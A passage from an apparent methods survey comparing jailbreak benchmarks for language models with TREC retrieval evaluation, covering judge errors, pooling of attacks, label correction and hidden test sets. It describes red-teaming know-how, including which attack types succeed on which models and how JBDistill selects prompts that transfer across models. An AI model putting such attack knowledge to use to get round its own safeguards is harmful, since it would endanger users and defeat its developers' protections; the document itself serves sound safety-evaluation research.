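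Two systems with the same α will get different reported rates if the judge makes different errors on them. The table below shows one of the team's examples as counts, with 100 responses from each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful responses | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful responses the judge catches | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless responses the judge wrongly counts | 8 | 15 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |
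| Responses the judge marks correctly | 80 | 80 |

The judge wrongly counts 16% of System A's harmless responses as harmful, and 30% of System B's. System B appears much less safe, although the two are equally safe and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If System B were safer, with only 40 harmful responses out of 100, the judge would catch 36 of them at the same error rates and wrongly count 18 of the other 60. The reported rate would be 54%, and System B would still look worse than System A.

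A judge can make more mistakes with one target model than with another. In one attack study, the judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Error rates can also differ between attacks. An attack that adds strings of nonsense to the request may draw more confused answers, and other researchers have found that common judges count some of those as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the judge's error rates separately for each target model and each attack, which they found studies rarely do.

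A judge's errors distort the success rate more when an attack gets more attempts. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly counts 1% of failed responses as successes. If its errors are independent and the attack gets 50 attempts per request, the reported success rate will be about 39.5% even if every response is harmless. A judge that does well when checked on individual responses can therefore be useless for scoring the best of 50 attempts.

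The requests need checking too. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused succeeded 31% to 52% of the time even without a jailbreak, depending on the model. For the political activities category, the original study had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the category's ten requests would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline, so a high success rate on these requests is weak evidence about a model's safety.

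### How often the judges are wrong

In September 2026, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compared six judges on responses that people had already labelled. Five ran on the same language model, so the differences among them come from their instructions and procedures. The sixth, from HarmBench, is a model trained for judging. The responses came from two datasets, JailbreakQR with 400 and JailMeter-Eva with 330. JailMeter-Eva is harder because it leaves out plain refusals, and people had labelled only 73 of its responses as successful attacks.

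JADES, a judge that splits each request into weighted sub-questions, came first on both datasets, agreeing with the human labels on 92.3% and 95.2% of responses. StrongREJECT's instructions came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench's judge came third. The judges from JailbreakBench and another benchmark, JailbreakRadar, did noticeably worse. JADES came first on another team's data as well as its own team's, so being tested on its own team's data probably doesn't explain its lead.

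High overall agreement can make a judge seem more accurate than it is. On JailMeter-Eva, JailbreakBench's judge agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but a judge that marked every response as a failure would have agreed 78% of the time. The published rates imply that JailbreakBench's judge found 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly counted 30 failures as successes. It would therefore report a success rate of about 26%, close to the true 22%, because its two kinds of error largely cancel. The errors might not cancel for an attack that produced a different mix of responses.

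Chao and colleagues compared the two judges in 2024 and preferred JailbreakBench's to HarmBench's. The 2026 study ranked them in the opposite order, but the results do not necessarily conflict, because the newer study ran JailbreakBench's instructions on a different language model. A judge consists of both instructions and a model, so testing one combination does not show how well another works.

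With the GuidedBench checklists of Huang and colleagues, the judge has less to decide and just looks for each item in the response. The checklists, which six safety experts reviewed, average 4.3 items, each of which is either something the answer must name or a step it must explain. For the earlier example of the detective novel, the list might contain the murderer's name and the murder weapon, and a response that gave only the name would score 50%.

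When three different language models marked the same responses, their scores varied at least 76% less with the checklists than with the other model-based methods. Part of this reduction comes from the scoring scale, because two judges who disagree on a yes-or-no score are a full point apart, while two who disagree on one checklist item in four are only a quarter of a point apart. The comparison with human experts is more convincing. Two experts labelled 700 responses and agreed with each other on 93% of them, and one of the models agreed with the experts on 97% and 95%.

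The team also collected responses that had failed in recognizable ways and counted how often each method called them successes. The figures are percentages.

| Type of failed response | Refusal phrases | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to help, then refuses | 8 | 31 | 22 | 6 |
| Gives only general advice | 36 | 13 | 25 | 9 |
| Rephrases the request | 88 | 64 | 17 | 5 |
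| Garbled text | 74 | 36 | 11 | 4 |
| Misunderstands the request | 73 | 22 | 39 | 7 |

These figures are approximate, because a language model sorted the responses into types and a few of the responses did contain some harmful information. HarmBench's broader definition of success may also account for some of its apparent errors. Still, HarmBench's judge is much more likely than StrongREJECT's to count garbled text as a success, while StrongREJECT's is more likely to count a response that misunderstands the question. An attack that tends to produce garbled text will therefore look better under HarmBench, and one that makes the target misunderstand the question will look better under StrongREJECT. Chouldechova and colleagues warn about unequal errors of this kind.

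The effect on rankings was smaller than one would expect from these numbers. The four model-based methods ranked the ten attacks in broadly the same order, but the search for refusal phrases ranked the attacks that need no access to the model's internals in almost the reverse of the checklists' order. If rankings are stable among reasonably careful judges, perhaps the choice of judge matters less than it seems. Retrieval researchers have relied on this argument for decades.

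### Assessors disagree in retrieval too

Critics of test collections often objected that relevance is a matter of opinion, so a collection records only one assessor's view. NIST tested this on topics from TREC-4, the 1995 round. According to NIST, one primary and two secondary assessors judged documents for each topic, with 14 assessors in all. They disagreed a great deal. Of the documents that at least one assessor in a typical pair marked relevant, both marked only around 40% relevant.

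In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) scored the TREC systems with different combinations of these judgments and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. NIST reports an average tau of 0.938, which means that about 3 in 100 pairs of systems changed places. Results were similar for other topics, measures and types of assessor.

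The ranking of the systems stayed stable, but their scores did not. Voorhees stresses in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that a system's absolute score changes with the assessor and has no meaning by itself. That is acceptable for retrieval researchers, who mainly want to know which method is better. A developer who wants to know whether a model is safe enough to release also needs the absolute score, and the TREC result gives no reason to trust it.

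Even for rankings, the result may not carry over to jailbreaks. In TREC, the label belongs to a document, and many systems retrieve the same document. Soboroff reports that in TREC-8, an average of 11 systems retrieved each relevant document and 3 retrieved each nonrelevant one. An assessor's odd decision therefore raises or lowers the scores of many systems together. Different assessors also handle different topics, so their peculiarities tend to average out. In a jailbreak test, each response comes from one attack on one model, and usually the same judge marks everything. If that judge is too generous to translated text, the error inflates only the translation attack's score, and it can do so on all 50 requests.

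In retrieval too, system rankings based on a language model's judgments can correlate highly with those based on human judgments and still badly misplace an unusual system. Voorhees, in *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, had a language model judge the documents from TREC-8 again. Its overlap with the human judgments was 0.356, close to what two people achieve, and the two system rankings correlated at 0.880. But one system, a manual run in which people had taken part in the searching, dropped 74 places out of 129.

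*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the human experiment on a collection from 2019. Eight retrieval researchers rejudged documents for its 43 topics, with two researchers per topic. Agreement was again low, but the order of systems changed little, with a correlation of about 0.9. The exceptions were mostly systems that use large language models or learned from their output, some of which fell significantly. Parry and colleagues suspect that some newer systems have come to fit the original assessors' particular opinions.

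A new jailbreak attack resembles the manual run more than the average TREC system, because researchers usually publish an attack for being different from earlier ones. Huang and colleagues found broad agreement among model-based judges, which is encouraging, but their comparison covers ten attacks, and the classifier in Nguyen and colleagues' study shows that not every trained model gives a similar ranking. Repeating Voorhees's experiment could settle much of this. Several groups of people would label the same responses from a few dozen attacks, and researchers would then check how far each attack moved in the ranking, as well as the average correlation between rankings.

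### How the spam track corrected its labels

Spam filtering is closer to jailbreak testing than document search is, since each message is either spam or not. TREC ran a track on it in 2005, partly on private mail that participants never saw. Cormack and Lynam (2005), in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, describe how the organizers prepared the labels. Reading every message was tedious and led to mistakes, so they used the filters to find labels that might be wrong:

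1. Start with a rough set of labels, for example from the mailbox owner's own reports of spam.
2. Run a filter over all the messages and list every one on which the filter and the label disagree.
3. Have a person look at each of those messages again and correct the label where it is wrong.
4. Repeat with different filters until no more labels change.

One mailbox, belonging to a person the organizers call Mr. X, contained 49,086 messages. He had used a spam filter and reported the mistakes he noticed. The first review pass moved 278 messages from legitimate mail to spam, later passes found fewer, and the fifth changed nothing. In all, the original labels had counted 421 spam messages as legitimate. These were less than 1% of the mailbox, but a filter that caught them would have appeared to be blocking legitimate mail. For the best filters, this would have inflated the number of such errors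 more than tenfold, so evaluating better systems requires more accurate labels.

The process also led the organizers to refine their decisions. In the public collection, built around mail from the energy company Enron, they first marked many sports betting pools, stock tips and religious mailings as spam, but later decided these messages were not spam. They built a search tool to treat all messages from one sender consistently.

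An outside check at least partly supports the result. The website SpamOrHam let the public vote on whether the messages were spam. Virus Bulletin (2006) reported 1,618 messages that several voters had seen and for which the overall vote differed from TREC's label. Some of the messages examined by then were indeed mislabeled, but the overall impression was that people are not very good at telling spam from genuine mail. More opinions would not necessarily have produced better labels than a careful second look.

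Jailbreak researchers could do the same with judges in place of filters. Huang and colleagues had 32,491 marked responses, and their judge models agreed with each other about 94% of the time. If two judges disagree on 6% of the responses, people would need to reread roughly 2,000, a manageable number. The published labels could then be used to check any later judge.

However, if the label and every filter make the same mistake, nobody looks at that message again. The spam organizers used several different filters to reduce this risk. Judges built on similar language models may share more of their mistakes than those filters did. Nguyen and colleagues suggest having people review a representative sample of all responses as well as the disagreements, which would reveal how many shared errors remain. Rereading also requires a common definition. The spam track defined spam in one sentence, but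 HarmBench and StrongREJECT treat a clumsy attempt to comply differently, and rereading it would not resolve that difference.

### The objection to using a model as judge

Soboroff has a more basic objection to letting a language model produce the labels. In any test with an answer key, the key represents perfect performance. If a search system finds a relevant document that the key mislabels or omits, the test counts the find as an error. A system that is better than the key therefore gets less than full marks, and the scores cannot distinguish it from a system that is worse. The limit is human judgment when people write the key, but when a model writes it, the limit is that model, and a better model released later will appear to be worse.

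He also argues that judging relevance and retrieving documents are the same task. If a model were an excellent judge of relevance, researchers would use it as the search engine. They often do, and the test then measures how closely a system resembles its judge.

Soboroff's argument about search has a parallel for jailbreaks. A model that reliably recognized harmful responses would make a good safety filter. If a developer uses the benchmark's judge as a filter and blocks every response it marks as harmful, the attack success rate falls to zero by construction, even if the judge misses some harmful responses. A milder form of this problem occurs whenever the defence and the judge come from the same family of models and miss the same things. The judge's limits matter most for technical answers, where a judge without the relevant expertise may mistake a confident, specific answer for a correct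 one.

Soboroff allows an exception when the judge has more information than the system it is judging, for example from training on human judgments for the same topics. Jailbreak judges usually do have some advantage. They receive the original harmful request, while a filter in a real product receives only the disguised version. The checklists in GuidedBench add to the advantage, because people decided beforehand what a harmful answer to each request would contain. The advantage lasts only while the target model's developers do not have the requests and checklists. Soboroff also suggests using a model to check a human assessor's work for mistakes, much as the spam filters did, although he warns that people tend to trust a computer's suggestions too much.

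## Pooling: building one test from many teams' results

Checking labels a second time is practical only when there aren't too many of them. A search collection with half a million documents and 50 topics has 25 million document-topic pairs, too many for any campaign to pay people to judge. With pooling, assessors judge only the documents that at least one participating system ranked near the top, and the scoring program treats all others as not relevant. Karen Spärck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen proposed pooling in 1975, and TREC was the first to use it.

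Jailbreak researchers also face more combinations of requests, attacks and models than anyone can test. Two recent projects already apply something like pooling to attacks. Whether that works depends on why pooling works for documents.

### A pool from three systems

Suppose the topic is lighthouses converted into hotels. Three systems each return a ranked list, and the organizer takes the top three documents from each.

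| System | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | d1 | d2 | d3 |
| B | d2 | d4 | d1 |
| C | d5 | d2 | d6 |

The lists have nine entries but only six different documents, because d1 and d2 appear more than once. These six are the pool. An assessor reads them without knowing which system returned which, and marks d1, d2 and d4 as relevant. System B therefore has three relevant documents out of three, System A has two and System C has one.

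A year later someone builds System D, which returns d2, d7 and d1. No assessor has read d7, so the scoring program counts it as not relevant, and System D gets two out of three, the same as System A. That score is right unless d7 is about a lighthouse hotel, in which case System D is as good as System B and its score is too low. The collection is reusable only if unread documents like d7 are nearly always irrelevant, or at least too few to change the comparison.

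### The real thing: TREC-8

*Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes how NIST built the collection for TREC-8, the 1999 round, which has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics. The 41 participants submitted 129 runs, and NIST took the top 100 documents for each topic from 71 of them, a number set by its budget. These lists had 355,000 entries in total, but they overlapped so much that the assessors had to make only 86,830 judgments. The pools ranged from 1,046 to 2,992 documents per topic, and the assessors found 4,728 relevant documents in all.

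The assessors had read about a third of one percent of the possible topic-document pairs. Voorhees explains that a random sample of the same size would have been almost useless because relevant documents are so rare. In TREC-8, with about 95 known relevant documents per topic, a random 1,737 of the 525,000 documents would contain, on average, about 0.3 relevant documents. Pooling works because even mediocre search systems are much better than chance at putting relevant documents near the top.

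### Would an absent team have had a fair score?

Anyone who uses a collection later is in the position of a team that stayed away when NIST built it. In 1998 Justin Zobel devised a test of reusability that pretends one of the actual participants had stayed away. It needs no new judgments. Voorhees, in *Building Reusable Test Collections*, sets out the version that works team by team:

1. Choose a team and find the relevant documents that only its runs contributed to the pool.
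2. Delete them from the judgments, so that they count as not relevant.
3. Score all the runs again and see how far the team's own runs fall in the ranking.
4. Do the same for every other team.

In the toy example, only System B returned d4. Without d4, System B's score drops from three out of three to two, which ties it with System A. If real teams' scores dropped that much, nobody could trust the collection to score a new team.

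Zobel removed documents from the pool one run at a time. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, prefer to remove a whole team's contribution, since runs from one organization often return much the same documents, and removing only one run would leave many of its documents in the pool. This stricter test changed scores by an average of 0.8% on TREC-8. Replacing the assessors can change scores by as much, so researchers have treated differences this small as noise. The averages were 6.3% and 8.0% for two of TREC's cross-language collections, where few teams took part in some languages, and Buckley and colleagues advise caution when using these collections.

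However, Zobel found that the pools missed many relevant documents. According to NIST, he also found that the missing documents were spread roughly evenly across systems but very unevenly across topics. A pool can therefore have large gaps and still give a fair comparison, as long as the gaps affect every system about equally.

### Neural systems on a collection from 1999

Zobel's test can use only the systems that took part. By the late 2010s critics had a more serious worry that neural retrieval models, which learn to match texts that share a meaning but use different words, might find relevant documents that every system of the 1990s had missed. Scoring with the old judgments would count those documents as irrelevant and lower the models' scores.

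Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin checked this by running five new systems (three neural models and two conventional baselines) on the TREC-8 topics. They pooled the top 50 documents from each with those from 52 old runs that NIST had left out of the original pools. TREC assessors then judged the 3,842 documents that nobody had read before. Only 158 were relevant, about 4%, and 18 of the 50 topics had none. No run had retrieved more than 23 of them, fewer than one for every two topics.

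The team then scored all 134 runs with the old judgments and again with the enlarged set. The two rankings by mean average precision, which rewards systems for ranking relevant documents early, were nearly identical, with a Kendall's tau of 0.9933. Rankings on single topics were less stable. On one topic, a neural run rose 53 places after the assessors found four more relevant documents, although its score increased only from 0.0022 to 0.0188.

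This is strong evidence that TREC-8 is reusable, but the team used neural models trained on other data and did not tune them, and two of the three ranked below the simpler baseline. A better-adapted model might have found more unknown relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues reply that the old judgments would produce an unfair score only if a system found many such documents and ranked them ahead of most of the known ones. They think this is unlikely, but concede that only reading the whole collection for every topic could rule it out.

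They credit much of the collection's quality to people. Thirteen of the 129 runs were manual, and some of these may have involved long interactive searching. The ten best runs were all manual, and manual runs alone contributed 1,131 of the relevant documents, almost a quarter of the total. To test whether neural models could have found these documents, the team deleted them and built new pools from the neural runs and the remaining automatic ones. The new pools recovered fewer than 100 of them.

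Oddly, the ranking of systems hardly changed even then, with a fifth of the known relevant documents gone (tau = 0.9818). The automatic runs had not retrieved the missing documents, so they lost almost nothing, and the manual runs were so far ahead that they stayed ahead. But the loss would have distorted an estimate of how many relevant documents exist, and a developer testing for jailbreaks needs absolute figures as well as rankings.

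### When the collection outgrows the pool

In 2005 TREC used AQUAINT, a collection of just over a million news documents. NIST pooled the top 55 documents from each of 50 runs. The runs were unusually varied, so NIST expected a good pool.

A run from the company Sabir Research was an exception. Sabir built its queries from documents already judged relevant to the same topics in an earlier collection, without relying on the wording of the topics. The run's overall score was only slightly above the median, but the 2,750 documents it put into the pools included about 405 relevant documents that no other run had contributed. That was the highest proportion for any run in TREC's main collections. Without Sabir's contribution to the pools, the run would have scored 0.202 instead of 0.266.

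Buckley and colleagues trace the problem to the words in the topic titles. Most systems rank documents that contain those words first. A larger collection has more such documents, and at some size they fill the pool, so assessors never see relevant documents that describe the subject in other words. For 48 of the 50 topics, title words were more common in AQUAINT's known relevant documents than in those of the older collection, which was half the size.

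TREC's web collections of 25 million pages were probably worse. On average, a title word occurred in nearly nine out of ten of their known relevant documents. But when the organizers removed one team at a time from the 2005 web collection, scores changed by only 3.9% on average. The teams had submitted such similar runs that they all missed the same documents, so removing any one team made little difference. Small changes on this test may therefore mean only that the teams' runs were similar, although large changes do reveal a faulty pool.

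Taking more documents from every run would help, but a collection of 25 million pages would need deeper pools than TREC's budget allowed. Another way to find more relevant documents within the budget is to read next from whichever run has recently supplied the most. In an experiment Voorhees describes, this went wrong on a topic with 324 relevant documents. One run had 98 relevant documents in its top 100, and it supplied a third of all the relevant documents selected, crowding out the other runs. She concludes that the goal is an unbiased set of relevant documents, not the largest possible one.

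A larger collection can also make scores less useful for comparing systems. In 2021, TREC's Deep Learning track moved to a collection 3.7 times as large as the previous one. For 40 of its 57 topics, more than half of the documents assessors read in the main judging period were relevant. The resulting collection was not reusable, and Voorhees reports that scores for the top few results bunched near the maximum and could no longer separate the systems reliably.

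### Putting attacks in the pool

In a pooled jailbreak test, several teams might write attack prompts for a common list of harmful requests. An organizer would then merge the prompts, remove duplicates and send the same pool to every target model. At TREC, the teams that contribute to the pool are also the ones scored, whereas here attackers would contribute the prompts and the models would be scored, even if their developers contributed nothing. Pooling relies on three assumptions, all of which are harder to meet with jailbreaks.

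Pooling assumes that the participants together find most of what matters. At TREC-8, 41 teams searched the same half million documents, and assessors could later read more of them to see what the pools had missed. Nobody can do the same for attacks, because the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a single missing attack can matter a great deal. It tested 30 published attacks against ten models. On one of these models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, half of the attacks never succeeded and the average success rate was 9.1%, but one attack succeeded on 82% of requests. Without that attack, the average would have been about 6.6%, and the other results would not have shown that anything was missing.

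Pooling also treats whatever nobody found as absent. For documents this is usually right, since 96% of those newly judged in the 2022 check were irrelevant. When it is wrong, Buckley and colleagues point out that the error can only lower a new system's score, so an improvement reported on a biased collection is probably real.

In a jailbreak benchmark, an attack missing from the pool may still work, and if it does, its absence makes the model look safer than it is. The argument that Voorhees and colleagues use to reassure people about TREC-8 does not apply here, because a search system has to find many unknown documents and rank them early before the old scores mislead anyone, whereas a new attack only has to succeed. A pooled success rate is therefore a lower bound. A high rate shows that a model is vulnerable, but a low rate is weak evidence that it would resist attacks outside the pool.

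The third assumption is that a judgment stays valid for later systems. This holds for documents, because later systems can return the same documents that were already labeled, but a new language model writes new responses, and no earlier judgment applies to them.

TREC ran into this difficulty in 1999, when it began testing question-answering systems. Voorhees and Tice (2000), in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, call a reusable test of this kind "fundamentally more difficult" to create, because answers have nothing equivalent to a document's identifier. Two systems can give the same correct answer in different words, and a program that has only the earlier judgments cannot reliably tell that the answers match. Voorhees later wrote that the track's judgments could not be used to score a completely new run, which kept the evaluations relatively expensive.

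Evaluators can reuse the list of things an answer should contain. For definition questions in 2003, TREC's assessors first listed the facts that belonged in a good answer, which they called nuggets. They listed six for "What is a golden parachute?", including that it is an agreement between a company and its top executives and that it pays those who lose their jobs. An assessor then read each system's answer and marked which nuggets it contained. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a nugget as a reusable unit of assessment, but someone still has to check each new answer against the list. The GuidedBench checklists apply the same idea to harmful content.

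Language models have greatly reduced the human work of checking. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, tested such checking on answers that teams had submitted to TREC in 2024. When a model both wrote the nuggets and checked the answers, the ranking of systems agreed strongly with the rankings based on human work, and it agreed more closely when the model did only the checking. Agreement on individual topics was less reliable, and the models seemed stricter than NIST's assessors. In a jailbreak campaign, people could likewise write the criteria and a model could apply them.

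Even with good criteria, assessors have more room to disagree about answers than about documents. When different assessors judged the 2003 definition answers, the resulting system rankings had a tau of 0.848, compared with 0.938 in NIST's experiment on documents. A campaign can reuse its requests, attacks and marking criteria for a new model, but it needs new verdicts. With 500 prompts and one response to each, every new model adds 500 responses to judge, and the judge may make errors on them.

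### Selecting prompts from a large pool

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, set out to make a benchmark that anyone can rebuild when models and attacks change. Their method, JBDistill, pools attack prompts and then selects from the pool:

1. Take 200 harmful requests from HarmBench.
2. Apply several existing attacks to each request, using four small open models as practice targets, and keep all the resulting prompts as candidates.
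3. Try the candidates on the four practice models and count how many of the four each prompt gets past.
4. Keep the 500 prompts with the highest counts and give this same set to every model under test.

Many automated attacks write different prompts for each target, so results are hard to compare and repeating them takes a lot of computation. JBDistill searches for prompts only once. It has one version for single exchanges and another for longer conversations, each with four attacks.

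The single-exchange prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average against ten models that were not used to select them. A random 500 prompts from the same pool succeeded 53.1% of the time, and HarmBench's own requests succeeded 18.4% of the time. Prompts that work on several small models evidently tend to work on other models too, including some larger and newer ones.

The selected prompts were worse for distinguishing between models. Zhang and colleagues measure this by the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, which was 71.1% for the selected prompts and 86.7% for the random ones. The share was lower because models score alike when most prompts work on most of them. TREC's 2021 collection had a similar problem with documents that were too easy to find. The selection also left out 45 of the 200 requests. Another rule, which picks the best prompts for each request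 in turn, kept all 200 and separated 84.4% of the pairs, with an average success rate of 73.3%. That trade-off seems better for a campaign that compares models.

The team also checked whether the results depend on how they built the benchmark. Removing the Llama or the Gemma models from the practice set changed the success rates of related models by at most 1.6 points, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. When they rebuilt the benchmark without any of its original prompts, 4 of the 45 pairs among the ten models changed order, giving a tau of 0.822 between the old and new rankings. Across five such changes, the average tau was 0.893. This agreement is respectable but lower than in the 2022 check of TREC-8, where only about 3 pairs in a thousand changed order.

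These checks did not address the larger worry of how the ranking would change if one of the attacks had been missing. The rebuilt benchmark used new prompts from the same attacks, and the other variants removed practice models or changed the number of prompts. The web collections passed their test partly because all the runs shared a blind spot, and four attacks chosen for being recent, widely used and readable could share one as well.

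The selection rule probably adds its own bias, because it favours prompts that get past many models. It will tend to discard a prompt that defeats only one family of models, however completely. Voorhees's warning about collecting the most relevant documents applies here, since the 500 most successful prompts are not a fair sample of the ways models fail. Zhang and colleagues say that JBDistill does not replace red teaming, and it is also limited to English text.

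### Gathering published attacks

While JBDistill pools finished prompts, Jailbreak Foundry pools attack methods, which then generate prompts for whatever model is being tested. Fang and colleagues built it to shorten the delay between an attack's publication and its inclusion in a common test. The system uses language models to plan, write and check a program for each attack based on the published paper, with the original code as a guide where it exists. This took an average of 28 minutes per attack.

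To measure fidelity, they ran each of the 30 attacks under settings as close as possible to those behind one result in its paper. The reproduced success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, with individual attacks ranging from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. Because the errors in opposite directions largely cancelled, the reproduced rates were on average only 0.26 points higher than the published ones.

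The system also made another attempt to repair any reproduction that fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, but it had no such step for reproductions that came out too high. The extra attempt raised six of the weakest reproductions by 8.6 points on average, so without it the overall average would have been a point or two lower. Correcting only the low results may be reasonable when the aim is a strong test, since a weak copy of an attack makes models look safe, but it means the near-zero average is partly a product of the design.

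For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared programs written from the paper alone with programs written from the paper and its code. The average success rate was 66.5% for the first group and 86.3% for the second, while the papers themselves reported 77.0%. Evidently, a written description often does not fully specify an attack. TREC avoids this problem by collecting each system's output rather than a description of it, and a jailbreak campaign could likewise ask teams for working code or finished prompts.

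The choice of attacks has a bias similar to the one in AQUAINT. Fang and colleagues included only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and only attacks that use text and do not need access to the model's internal calculations. These criteria excluded attacks for which AdvBench is a poor test, such as those on models that accept images. The common test used AdvBench requests and a single judge for all ten models. Each attack ran with the settings from its own paper, so the number of attempts varied between attacks.

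Even so, the results are useful for planning a pool because they show how much an attack's success depends on the model. Six of the 30 attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.1, but another succeeded on 94% of requests. That attack never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B and always succeeded against Qwen3-14B. Against GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts in response to the model's replies did better than attacks that try many variants and keep the best, by 71.5% to 45.0%. Against GPT-5.1, the second type did better, by 50.9% to 26.8%. If a pool had included only one of these types, the choice of type would have determined which of the two models looked more resistant.

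A pool of attacks also carries a risk that a pool of news articles does not, because anyone who obtains the attacks has a tested set of working jailbreaks. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make misuse easier.

### Leaving one team out of an attack pool

An adaptation of Zobel's test can show how much a pooled attack set depends on any one contributor. Suppose four teams contribute attacks on the same 100 requests, and the organizer runs all of them against three models. A request counts against a model if any attack in the pool succeeds on it. The organizer then repeats the count, leaving out each team's attacks in turn. The numbers in this table are invented.

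| Attacks in the pool | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four teams | 40 | 46 | 50 |
| Without Team 1 | 37 | 44 | 48 |
| Without Team 2 | 38 | 43 | 49 |
| Without Team 3 | 36 | 44 | 23 |
| Without Team 4 | 39 | 44 | 48 |

With all four teams' results pooled, Model X ranks safest and Model Z least safe. Removing Team 1, 2 or 4 lowers each model's count by at most three and doesn't change the ranking. Removing Team 3 lowers Model Z's count from 50 to 23 and makes it rank safest, so without that team the campaign would have recommended the wrong model.

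The average fall over the twelve comparisons is only 4.25 requests, which seems harmless, so an organizer should also report the largest fall. The check takes almost no extra work, because the responses and verdicts already exist and only need to be recounted.

It needs three precautions that the original test does not. Removing a team's attacks also shrinks the pool, and a smaller pool would succeed less often even if every team had sent the same attacks. As one precaution, the organizer should therefore run a separate comparison that removes the same number of attempts at random, and check whether removing the team lowers the count by more. In the invented case, if random removal lowered Model Z's count by two or three, the other 24 or so would be due to what Team 3's attacks do differently.

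The judge can also create false discoveries. If it wrongly marks a harmless response as a success, that response will often look like a discovery by a single team, because no other attack succeeded on that request. The invented table contains 51 successes found by only one team across the three models, 27 of them from Team 3 on Model Z. People could reread all 51 responses in an afternoon, and should do so before anyone draws conclusions about Model Z.

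Finally, teams may use the same attacks. If Teams 1 and 2 both use the same published attack, removing either team's results changes nothing, just as removing one run changed little when the same organization had submitted a similar one. The organizer can guard against this by also leaving out all attacks of one type at a time, regardless of team. Human red teamers, perhaps recruited through a public contest, should be a separate group because the manual runs at TREC-8 found much that the automatic runs missed.

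A pool that passes all these checks could still lack attacks that every team missed, and only attacks from outside the pool can reveal that. TREC could test for this in 2020 with TREC-COVID, which built a collection of coronavirus research in five rounds over a few months. Voorhees rescored the first round's runs after adding the second round's judgments. The old and new rankings by mean average precision had a tau of 0.9505, but one run fell 19 places. A jailbreak campaign could run each year's new attacks on the previous year's models as well as the current ones, provided the old models are still available. If last year's safest model does badly against the new attacks, the organizers will know roughly how far to trust this year's ranking.

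## Hidden test sets and the effect of repeated use

A pool of attacks that passes every check in its first year may be of little use in its second, because developers have had time to train their models on it. Search researchers built test collections to be reused, but a test loses value when the people being scored can study its items or keep trying until their scores improve. Organizers have found several ways to limit this.

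### Three ways of hiding a test

In ad hoc retrieval, TREC's main search task, the topics are new each year, and teams cannot look up the answers because NIST judges documents only after the deadline. For some of the mail in TREC's spam track, teams submitted working software, and the mail's owners ran it on messages the teams never saw. A leaderboard, by contrast, is always open. For MS MARCO, a series of large search datasets first released in 2016, teams submit results when they are ready, and the organizers return a score based on hidden answers.

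| | TREC ad hoc | TREC spam track, private mail | MS MARCO leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What teams hand in | Ranked lists | Working filters | Ranked lists |
| What teams see beforehand | Documents and topics | None of the mail | Documents and queries |
| When the answers exist | After the deadline | Before it | Before the first submission |
| How often a team can try | Once a year | Once a year, with up to four filters | Up to twice a month |

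*Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* (Lin, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes a TREC round as a simultaneous game and a leaderboard as a sequential one. On a leaderboard, everyone sees each move, and every submission leaks some information about the hidden set.

*MS MARCO* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) compares such arrangements by how easily researchers can fool themselves through repeated testing. It considers TREC's single yearly attempt the gold standard, leaderboards somewhat worse, and reusable test collections the worst, since anyone can try any number of variants on them in private and publish only the best. TREC's collections also become reusable as soon as NIST releases them, but by then each has had one blind round. The public requests in AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench have been open to unlimited private testing from the start.

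### Filters that travel to the mail

The organizers of the 2005 spam track wanted to test filters on real mail, but few people will publish their mail. Cormack and Lynam therefore used both public and private collections, partly to find out how much less realistic a public collection is.

The public collection combined about 43,000 messages from Enron with roughly 50,000 spam messages from 2005. The organizers altered names, addresses and dates to make the spam look as if it had reached Enron in 2001 and 2002. They searched for traces of the forgery that a filter might pick up, and removed a handful, such as incorrect daylight saving time. The full collection and four subsets with different proportions of spam made five public sets. The three private sets were Mr. X's mailbox and two other people's, which held 7,006 and 170,201 messages.

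Twelve groups submitted 44 filters, and the organizers added nine versions of popular open-source filters. To make it possible for strangers to run them all, every filter had to respond to the same five commands:

1. Initialize: set up whatever files the filter needs.
2. Classify: read one message, decide whether it is spam, and give a score for how likely that is.
3. Train on legitimate mail: learn that a message it has just classified was legitimate.
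4. Train on spam: learn that the message was spam.
5. Finalize: remove the files.

The organizers' program ran the filter on each mailbox's messages in date order and gave it the correct label after each verdict. Filters could not use the network, to protect privacy and keep results repeatable. This ruled out online blacklists, but it also left filters no permitted way to send mail back to their makers.

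Running other people's software was difficult. Thirteen groups first sent in pilot versions so that the organizers could report problems to them. Even so, one of the final filters failed on every message larger than 100 KB, and two others took 12 and 22 days to process a single mailbox.

The teams submitted their filters before they received the public mail, then ran those filters on it unchanged. In a preliminary analysis, Cormack and Lynam found that the public results differed from the private results no more than the private results differed from one another. They had expected large anomalies in the public results.

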